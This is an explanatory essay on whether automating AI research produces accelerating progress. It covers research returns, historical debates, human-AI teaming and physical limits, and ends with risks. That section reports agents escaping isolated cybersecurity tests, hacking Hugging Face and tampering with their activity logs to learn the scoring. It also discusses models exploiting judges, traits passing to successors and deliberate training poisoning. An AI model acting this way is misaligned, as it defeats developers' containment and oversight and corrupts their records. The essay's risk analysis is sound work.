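The same figures imply a high return to research, although they sound like strong evidence against acceleration. Transistor density doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times (2<sup>4.2</sup> is about 18). The return is therefore about 5, compared with 1 to 2 in most estimates for AI software. In the simple model of the software loop, a return of 5 means that each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the last.

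Chip technology probably wouldn't accelerate that fast. In that model every improvement speeds up the AI at once, whereas new chips reach a fleet only gradually. Shrinking transistors also requires test batches that each take months, and extra AI researchers can't make a batch finish sooner. Transistor density is also not the same as work per watt, and the historical return may not last because some parts of a transistor are already only a few dozen atoms across. Chip technology is a slower loop than software, but Bloom and colleagues' figures give no reason to think it is a weaker one.

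### Robots in the factory

Chip factories already move wafers automatically, but people still do most of the work of constructing the factories, installing and repairing the machines, making their parts, and building power stations. Robots that could do all this would end the shortage of skilled workers, and they could work day and night and build more robots. AI could then expand its own supply of chips without waiting for people to do the physical work.

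80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the effect of more chips. The number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year. If companies can run 270 million AIs in one year, they could run about 540 million the next, even if nobody improved the software.

Robots would not automatically make computing power grow faster than it does now, though. If robots and factories together needed three years to build a complete copy of themselves, their output would double every three years, which is much slower than the present doubling time of seven to nine months. AI computing grows so fast today because it is taking factory space, memory, electricity and money from the rest of the economy, and it can't keep doing that once it uses most of them. To accelerate growth after that point, robots would have to shorten the time it takes to build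 a factory as well as replace the people who build it.

### Weak loops in combination

Forethought's percentages treat each loop separately, but the loops would run at the same time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out how they combine. The paper is not independent support for Forethought's view, because two of its four authors are Halperin and Houlden, whose mathematics Forethought relied on. In its model, progress in one research sector, such as software or chips, makes research in the others more productive. The paper calls growth "explosive" when its percentage rate keeps rising.

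An example with invented numbers shows how two weak loops can produce acceleration together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software makes software research 0.7% faster, and that a 1% improvement in chips makes chip research 0.7% faster. If the loops are separate, the percentage growth rate of each technology falls, because research has to speed up by 1% for every 1% improvement to keep that rate steady. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in either technology also makes research on the other 0.4% faster. If both technologies improve by 1%, software research speeds up by 0.7% + 0.4%, or 1.1%, and so does chip research. This is more than 1%, so growth in both technologies accelerates.

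The links between sectors generally differ in strength, so adding two numbers isn't enough. Economists put all the links in a table with one row and one column for each technology. The table's *dominant eigenvalue* is a single number that measures the strength of the whole network. Acceleration sustains itself when this number is above 1.

In another loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under fairly simple assumptions, the strengths of this investment loop and the software loop add together. They divide the investment loop into two parts. Extra compute or data for training makes models more capable directly, while extra compute for experiments and AI researchers helps find better algorithms.

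The rough estimate for the software loop was 0.56, so investment would have to contribute more than 0.44 for the total to pass 1. Nobody knows whether it does. The calculation requires five more elasticities, including how much revenue rises when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues don't try to estimate the total because they expect the economic loops to be slower.

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, with numbers chosen to match recent trends in AI. If AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

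The 5% is the most interesting part of this result because it suggests that software research could set off explosive growth with very little help from robots. The six-year figure is much less reliable. TSMC would need seven years to build two factories one after the other at the pace of its first Arizona factory. The simulation also starts from fully automated software research, which no company has achieved.

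Cunningham and colleagues point out that the investment loop is already running for individual AI companies. OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's total, partly because a company with enough money can buy a larger share of the available chips. The industry as a whole can't grow this way. Its spending on data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that much faster growth in compute would require dramatic economic changes. If spending doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in three years, about a quarter of current US GDP.

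Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow, or sell shares to keep expanding at the same pace. Lenders and shareholders will pay for more chips only while they expect AI to earn the money back. If they lost confidence, the investment loop would weaken even if chip designs kept getting better.

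## Does progress depend on redesigning the mind that makes it?

Human brains have changed very little in ten thousand years, but in that time people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. They did it by farming, trading, specialising, writing things down and building better tools. This is a problem for the argument from redesign, according to which human capability will stay about where it is because nobody can redesign a brain.

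Growth has also become much faster without anyone redesigning the human brain. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth became almost 300 times as fast with farming, then another 60 times as fast with industry.

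If tools, knowledge and institutions matter this much, the ability to edit itself may give an AI less of an advantage than it seems. Several objections start from this idea. Some count against the conclusion that AI will pull far ahead of people, but most count only against the conclusion that AI progress will accelerate.

### The layer that people never changed

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this history on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky pointed out that the animals improved by natural selection hardly ever improved the process itself. Sexual reproduction was a rare exception because it let evolution combine useful genes from two parents. People then improved their tools and science, but their brains stayed the same. Progress still sped up because each discovery made others possible. Yudkowsky expected far more from an AI that could rewrite itself, since its discoveries would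 also improve the mind making them.

Hanson tested this idea against history. If changes in how people think matter most, inventions such as writing and the scientific method should have caused the biggest jumps in growth, but Hanson didn't think they had. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without setting off an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

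Yudkowsky replied that population and output are poor measures of how well a process finds new designs. A new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy could replace the old kind, and the number of wolves would fall because there are only so many rabbits to eat. He thought farming mattered because it supported about a hundred times as many people and its surpluses let some of them specialise. Hanson answered that he couldn't see how Yudkowsky could have much confidence in his theory without a useful connection to the historical record.

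Hanson made the stronger argument in that exchange, but his reading of history offers little comfort to people who hope to keep up with AI. If growth came from having more thinkers and organising them better, AI companies can do both by running more copies of a model and dividing the work between them, without redesigning anything. A gap between AI and humans could therefore open even if self-editing turned out to be fairly unimportant.

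Hanson himself expected something like this. He imagined companies selling software copies of human brains, which he called bots, and thought that bots and their owners would soon dominate the world economy. But he doubted that one project could leave all the others behind. He expected the leader to be no more than about a year ahead, because ideas leak and most gains come from many small improvements. He also thought the easy improvements would soon run out, and that the ability to change itself would not give an AI the wisdom to make useful changes. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that the first successful project could staff itself with millions of copies of a few experts who shared its aims, and then buy much of the world's hardware.

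Events since 2008 have supported some of Hanson's views and undercut others. Several companies now have leading models of similar ability, as he would have predicted. But two changes accounted for most of the gain in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That is more concentrated than he expected, though the gain arrived gradually as training runs grew. His timing has held up worst. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away and saw nothing special about the AI boom of the time. That is much harder to believe now that AI does a large share of the engineering at leading AI companies.

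Hanson also used the earlier jumps in growth to predict how fast the next one would be. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that nobody would estimate the damage from a nuclear bomb by extending a trend in economic history rather than by working out what the bomb does. This objection is fair, but nobody understands AI progress nearly as well as physicists understand bombs, so historical trends still provide some useful evidence.

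### Brains and their surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more basic objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence isn't a property of the brain alone, because what someone can do also depends on their body, upbringing, culture and tools. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal language, and a clever person born 10,000 years ago could not have become a physicist. If brains mattered most, Chollet added, people with extremely high IQs would already have taken over the world. On this view, improving only the brain would be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't increase the factory's total output.

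Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He accepted that every mind needs an environment, but argued that a different brain can make an enormous difference. Chimpanzees share a planet with people, yet no upbringing would enable one to build a rocket. In his view, the small effects of high IQ don't show otherwise, because all human brains have nearly the same design, and even Einstein's was not a hundred times as large as other people's or ten thousand times as fast.

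Part of the dispute concerned the *no free lunch theorem*, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. From this, Chollet concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist, only intelligence suited to particular problems.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of a coin that may be biased. Laplace's simple rule estimates the chance of heads as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about 67%. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73%. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. None of these methods helps if every sequence of tosses is equally likely, but the real world is full of patterns. The theorem therefore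 doesn't rule out one mind being better than another at nearly every problem that people care about.

Chollet also argued that building an AI takes a whole civilisation and its accumulated knowledge, so no individual could do it, and no AI could build a better AI by itself. Yudkowsky's main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program. People had studied Go for thousands of years, but the program started with only the rules and, by playing against itself, far surpassed the best human players in three days. He also mentioned a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Large groups often combine their abilities badly, so an AI might be able to outdo a whole civilisation without matching its total brainpower.

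AlphaGo Zero shows that a single system can sometimes overtake everything a civilisation has learned about a subject. The same might not happen in AI research, because a computer can play millions of games of Go with a definite winner each time, whereas an experiment on a large model takes weeks and may give an unclear result. The Kasparov game is weaker evidence, since it was only one game and took him four months.

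Language models got most of their abilities from text that people wrote, so Chollet was right that culture matters, but they absorbed it in months. Yudkowsky had asked in 2017 why an AI couldn't "eat the Internet", and developers have since trained models on a large part of it. Unlike a child who grew up alone, a new model starts with much of civilisation's written knowledge and can use civilisation's software tools. Chollet's point about surroundings is therefore much weaker now, and it was the part of his case that could have ruled out a large gap.

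His other point, about bottlenecks, has held up better. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His example is science, which he says has made steady progress for decades even though each discovery helps with the next.

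Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy, and doubted that a single AI would have the same trouble. He also roughly estimated how much human brains hold back AI research. He guessed that if researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. The processor guess looks too low today, since AI companies have made much of their progress by using more compute. If compute matters more than Yudkowsky thought, faster thinking probably matters less. The bottleneck objection therefore remains a serious argument against acceleration, but an AI that improves more slowly could still end up far ahead of people.

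### Compilers and locked rooms

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in The New Yorker in 2021, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang asked readers to imagine a person with an IQ of 300. Such a person could solve many hard problems, but Chiang saw no reason to think they could raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350. Nobody has ever become smarter by working out how their own mind operates and then improving it.

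He also compared self-improving AI to an optimising compiler, which turns engineers' code into chip instructions that run faster. The compiler is itself a program, so an engineer can use it to compile its own code:

1. The engineer writes the code for an optimising compiler and translates it with a crude, older compiler. The result does its job properly but runs slowly.
2. The engineer then uses this slow version to translate the same code again. The new version runs faster, because this time an optimising compiler produced it.
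3. Repeating the step changes nothing. The slow and fast versions follow the same rules, so they turn the same code into the same instructions.

A compiler run on its own code improves itself only once. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked why people can't keep repeating this to make the compiler faster and faster.

Nobody changes the rules in the code written in the first step, so the compiler has nothing new to find. An AI that writes a better compiler or training method does change the rules. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents kept finding improvements over 80 rounds because each round could add something new to the code. Chiang's comparison does apply to the language model inside those agents, which stayed fixed and limited how much they could improve.

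Chiang considered what would happen if people made an AI faster without understanding it. Running a program as capable as an average programmer at 100 times the speed for a year, he wrote, would be like locking a person in a room for a century with one programming task. He meant the comparison to be discouraging, but a programmer could get a lot done in a century. The program also wouldn't be isolated, because an AI company would let it read new research, run experiments and exchange findings with thousands of copies of itself.

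cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, makes two further replies. The first is that a step from 300 to 350 sounds impossible only because it is so large, and 50 steps of one point would get to the same place. This helps only if the steps don't keep shrinking. The second reply is better. People can't attach a second brain to their own, but developers can give an AI more compute, and it often becomes more capable even though nobody understands the network that results.

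Developers have since improved models many times in this way, which makes Chiang's claim about self-understanding much weaker. He was right that AI researchers can't treat intelligence as a single number. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that a very capable AI may fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, and that a high score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee broad ability. But an AI can contribute to AI research without an IQ of 350 if it is good at the tasks involved.

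Like Chollet, Chiang thought that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation, not in individuals. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly agrees, but says that Chiang's essay assumes computers would work without people. So far AI has improved with people closely involved. Chiang's objection still applies to an AI that improves itself in isolation, but AI could pull far ahead of people without being isolated.

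### Machines that build machines

Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, argues that machines have always helped to build better machines. Engineers use the latest tools to make the next ones, and computers have long done calculations for them that no person could do. He quotes a 2010 essay by Ramez Naam that uses Intel as an example. Intel's engineers designed chips on computers that ran on Intel's earlier chips. Better chips allowed better simulations, which helped the engineers design still better chips. The company grew for decades, but its percentage growth slowed.

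Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* gives a similar example. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, hoped that a team using computers to improve its own tools could pull ahead of everyone else. According to a summary of the post, the mouse made people more productive but not much better at finding further productivity gains.

In both cases, computers took over the calculations but people still made the decisions, which limited the overall gain, as Amdahl's law predicts. If AI could also make the decisions, this limit would disappear. Intel's history is therefore good evidence about loops that include people, but not about loops where AI does their work too.

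Vinding questions whether programmers are the main bottleneck. He says that even with a million times as many, progress would soon run into hardware and energy limits. Speeding up AI would then require speeding up the whole economy.

Evidence from AI companies partly contradicts Vinding. Anthropic's agents spent most of their session time in August 2026 waiting for human input, so human attention was holding back some of the work, at least there. But most research compute goes to experiments, and new chips still take months to make. Vinding's argument is strongest against an acceleration that spreads to the whole economy within a year or two. It gives little reason to doubt that AI could become much better than people at intellectual work, since that wouldn't require the whole economy to speed up.

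### Are the growth assumptions justified?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human intelligence. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence.

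He gives an example of how such forecasts can fail. A 1960 model fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The world now has about 8 billion people, and growth has slowed sharply. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes an illustrative model with the same kind of curve. In that model, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

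Thorstad's other reasons concern diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad says replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't prevent such a decline, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

He is right that ideas can get harder to find no matter who looks for them. But some estimates of the return to research are above the dividing line and others are below it, so diminishing returns alone don't settle the question.

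Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in compute had brought only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. But steady gains can still leave people far behind. In chess, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>) per game, counting a draw as half a point. Suppose a program starts level with the world champion and gains 40 points a year (an invented rate). Its expected score against the champion would be 91% after ten years and 99% after twenty.

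Research could accelerate even if test scores rise at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes researchers a fixed percentage more productive. If so, a linear rise in the score would produce exponential growth in researchers' productivity.

Thorstad's case is therefore much stronger against acceleration than against a large gap between AI and humans. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for an intelligence explosion, but it would still create an enormous gap within one person's career.

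He also criticises Chalmers for defending the proportionality thesis with a single example, the large difference between what Turing could design and what an average person could. One success early in the history of computing can't show that gains will continue through many rounds of improvement. METR's more recent estimate that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 is far better evidence than Chalmers had. It makes the start of an acceleration more plausible, but it covers only about a year, so it can't show that the acceleration will last.

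### Can people keep up by using AI?

If tools made people much more capable in the past, AI might do the same, and people who used it well might keep up with it. That depends on whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI, and the two together did the same task. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

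Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on recognising birds in photographs, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. More generally, combining them usually helped when people were better than the AI, probably because people could tell when to rely on their own judgement. When the AI was better, people often overruled its correct answers.

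Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone mainly on tasks that required a decision. They did somewhat better on tasks such as writing text or making images, but that gain could have been due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Nearly all the AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's. If the same pattern holds now, people will add less as AI overtakes them on more tasks.

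More recent work suggests that even a capable AI can be hard to use well. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35%, and did no better than people using a search engine or another method they would normally use. Those using the models often left out important details or didn't take up correct suggestions. The participants weren't doctors and the models date from 2024, so experts with newer models would probably do better.

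People can also learn from AI. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AI programs overtook the best humans, and players began to try more new moves. Despite this improvement, professionals still have no realistic chance against a top program in an ordinary game.

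People may instead lose skills that they hand over to AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

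A person can still be valuable where AI has odd weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a top program using a tactic another program had discovered. He needed no computer help during the games. But developers can train a program against a weakness once they know about it, so this kind of advantage may not last.

People still contribute a lot to AI research, because agents often need help with longer tasks and do worse on open-ended questions. For now, a good researcher working with AI agents does better than either would alone.

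That advantage may become harder to keep as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI needs eight hours for a piece of work and a person needs one hour to check it, so the whole job takes nine hours. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, its part takes about five minutes, but the check still takes an hour. The whole job is then only about eight times as fast, and checking takes over 90% of the time. A company could save time by checking only a sample of the work or having another AI check it, but people would then know less about what the AI was doing.

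In one sense, human capability would keep growing as it long has, without any change to the brain, since people with AI could cure diseases and design machines that they couldn't manage alone. But people still had to decide what to do with earlier tools. If AI becomes better at those decisions too, people could have far more powerful tools than before and still contribute very little to the result.

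## How far ahead of people could AI get, and what would that put at risk?

AI could get far ahead of people within a few years even if its progress never sped up. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e. As a rough estimate, with no growth in training compute, better software would then add 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points a year, and 36 points in five years. That is nearly as much as the 41 points between GPT-4, from March 2023, which Epoch AI scores at 125.8, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, which it scores at 167.

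The same method roughly reproduces the recent rate of progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add 9 to 10 points a year to the gains from software. Together they give 16 to 18 points a year, a little more than the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

Projecting the trend forward is much shakier, partly because researchers disagree about how fast software improves:

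| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | ECI points per year | ECI points in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Small training runs | 2.6 | 13 |
| 2.5 times | The largest training runs | 6 | 30 |
| 3 times | Initial training of language models | 7 | 36 |
| 10 times | Every stage of development | 15 | 75 |

The lowest rate matters most if the supply of chips stops growing, because companies then couldn't get the gains that appear only in larger training runs. Even a steady pace requires increasing research effort, which has to come from more staff and chips or from AI.

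The index also doesn't measure how far AI is from human ability, because no person has a score on it. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A gain of 36 points is nearly twice the difference between those two models, but nobody can convert it into a number of human experts.

AI may also be much less capable at real work than its benchmark scores suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and office work often has neither. If Naam is right, AI could gain dozens of points on the index while its lead over people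 in messy work grew much less.

### Physical and practical ceilings

Physics limits how energy-efficient computing can get, but today's chips are far from that limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Nvidia's H100 chip draws about 700 watts and can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, roughly 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If we assume 1,000 for illustration, the chip still uses about 250,000 times the minimum for erasing that many.

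Ordinary transistors will reach their limits much sooner. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that they could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were in 2023. At the recent improvement rate of 1.28-fold a year, that would take a little over 20 years. This limits one technology, but it still leaves a lot of room for AI to improve, and better algorithms can get more out of each operation.

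Some tasks limit how well anyone can perform. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, however intelligent they are. Weather forecasting has a less strict limit. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times as accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, since 1,000 is about ten doublings.

Other tasks include steps that faster thinking would not shorten. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those are trials in patients (invented figures), an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that even AI far above human level might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation could hold it back.

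These limits keep the gap between AI and people small only where human experts are already close to the limit. Chess has a limit too, since nobody can play better than perfectly, but people were far enough below it that programs now reliably beat them. Human experts are probably close to the limit in some practical skills, but there is little reason to expect that in AI research, hacking or long-range planning.

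### Faster, more numerous or better at thinking

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to outdo people. It can think faster, consist of many minds working together, or think better. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person would do a year of thinking in under four days. Having many minds helps with work that they can share. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

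Better thinking is harder to define, because it means finding answers that more time or more people would not have found. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move in the second game that commentators first took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent.

The kind of lead AI has over people matters for safety. If AI were only faster and more numerous, people could understand any piece of its work, but there would be too much to examine. If AI also thought much better, people might be unable to judge even one piece. Anthropic's engineers report that the first problem has already begun. The second exists in games and parts of mathematics, but much less in AI research, where human experts still find plenty to correct in AI's work.

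### How a large lead could become a catastrophe

AI that outdoes people becomes dangerous if it pursues goals that people didn't intend and can't correct, or if a few people use it against everyone else, though being outdone isn't harmful in itself. Chan and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, humanity could be marginalised or go extinct. They also expect large benefits, such as medical cures arriving years or decades earlier.

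Faster progress would leave **less time to test each model**. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If testers then needed eight weeks to examine a new model, the company could make 80 weeks of progress at today's pace before they finished, and the results would apply to a model it had long since replaced.

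Nobody has observed anything close to a tenfold speedup, and METR estimates that Anthropic's is about twofold. Testing could also get faster, since AI can do much of it, and in cybersecurity attackers and defenders would both get faster. In biology, however, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. A company can also pause AI development for a while. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios.

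Human **overseers might be unable to judge the work**. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, treats the volume of research that people would have to supervise as itself a danger. If a company had a million AI researchers and 2,000 human ones (invented figures), each person would have 500 AIs to supervise and less than a minute a day for each. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that Dawn Song, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, says monitoring AI agents already takes AI.

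The quality of automated research is a problem as well as the quantity. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit, and that models trained on their own judgements learn to exploit the judge. Training a model on its own work also goes badly where no program can check the answers. This affects much of safety research, because no program can score whether a model's goals are good.

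Having AI check other AI would help if the two made different mistakes. Two independent checkers that each catch 90% of serious faults will together catch 99%. But if the checkers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the second may catch nothing the first missed. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say recent models have become harder to oversee.

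**Errors in an AI's goals could pass to its successors** if nobody catches them. Companies often train new models on text that older models wrote, and this can pass on traits that nobody intended to pass on. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, made a model favour owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A tendency to give harmful answers spread in a similar way. The effect generally did not occur when the two models came from different base models, so developers may be able to avoid this particular problem.

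The model in the owl experiment wasn't carrying out a plan. Chan and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which an AI deliberately "poisons" the training of its successors. This may not happen, since an AI with unwanted goals might have its own reasons not to build a successor, as Salib argues. But accidental errors also add up. If each new generation had a 1% chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 10% after 10 generations and 39% after 50. A faster loop would get through those generations sooner. Developers could restore an earlier model, but only if they noticed the fault and still controlled the systems running the new one.

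Containment has already failed seriously once. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the tests were scored. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

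This is good evidence that agents can break out of a test environment and cooperate in ways nobody asked for, but weak evidence that they would try to take power. The tests were about hacking, and the agents seem to have been trying to get a better score. A more capable group of agents might spread to computers that their developer doesn't control, which would be much harder to undo.

These safeguards are not independent. A fast feedback loop would put pressure on all of them at once, which is the main reason to worry about speed. As a made-up example, suppose an AI has acquired dangerous goals, and testing, oversight and containment each have a 10% chance of failing to stop it. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail 0.1% of the time. If a rushed schedule raises each chance to 50%, all three fail 12.5% of the time.

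**Power could also become concentrated in whichever company or government leads**, even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival now leads by half a year of progress. If AI made both companies ten times as fast and the leader stayed six months ahead, its lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A leader with that advantage in cyberattacks or weapons research might not need anyone else's cooperation. Chan and colleagues add that rivals who saw this coming could be tempted to attack first.

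No direct evidence supports a lead of this size, and several things make one less likely. Employees change jobs, secrets leak, and rivals make the same discoveries. Companies also need revenue, which is hard to earn from a model that nobody outside the company can use. Limited electricity and chips would slow the leader too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

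Besides takeover and concentrated power, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists problems such as new weapons, the permanent entrenchment of one group's values, and the treatment of AIs that might have interests of their own. Some of these problems would arise before there was a well-behaved superintelligence to solve them, so they couldn't all be left to it.

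### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They worried that it would amplify every other risk (18 interviews) and that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it (17 interviews). Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

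The 80% figure is not a reliable measure of opinion in the field, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. The researchers found seven people through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

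Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail. Academics pointed to a long history of broken promises in AI, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups' incentives could bias them, since companies have to impress investors and academics sceptical reviewers. About 60% of all participants distinguished running experiments from choosing them, and often expected choosing to be harder for AI.

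Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research models increasingly to themselves. Two common reasons were that a public release would help competitors and that the chips would be worth more doing research than serving customers. If this happened, outsiders might not learn about an acceleration until it was well under way.

### Forecasts that disagree by decades

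The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027, speeds up its own development, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

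Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the scenario's acceleration starts with coding and AI research. Someone could expect automated AI research in 2028 and still think AI will need decades to match good professionals in every office job, but they would have to explain why so much extra research would take so long to help.

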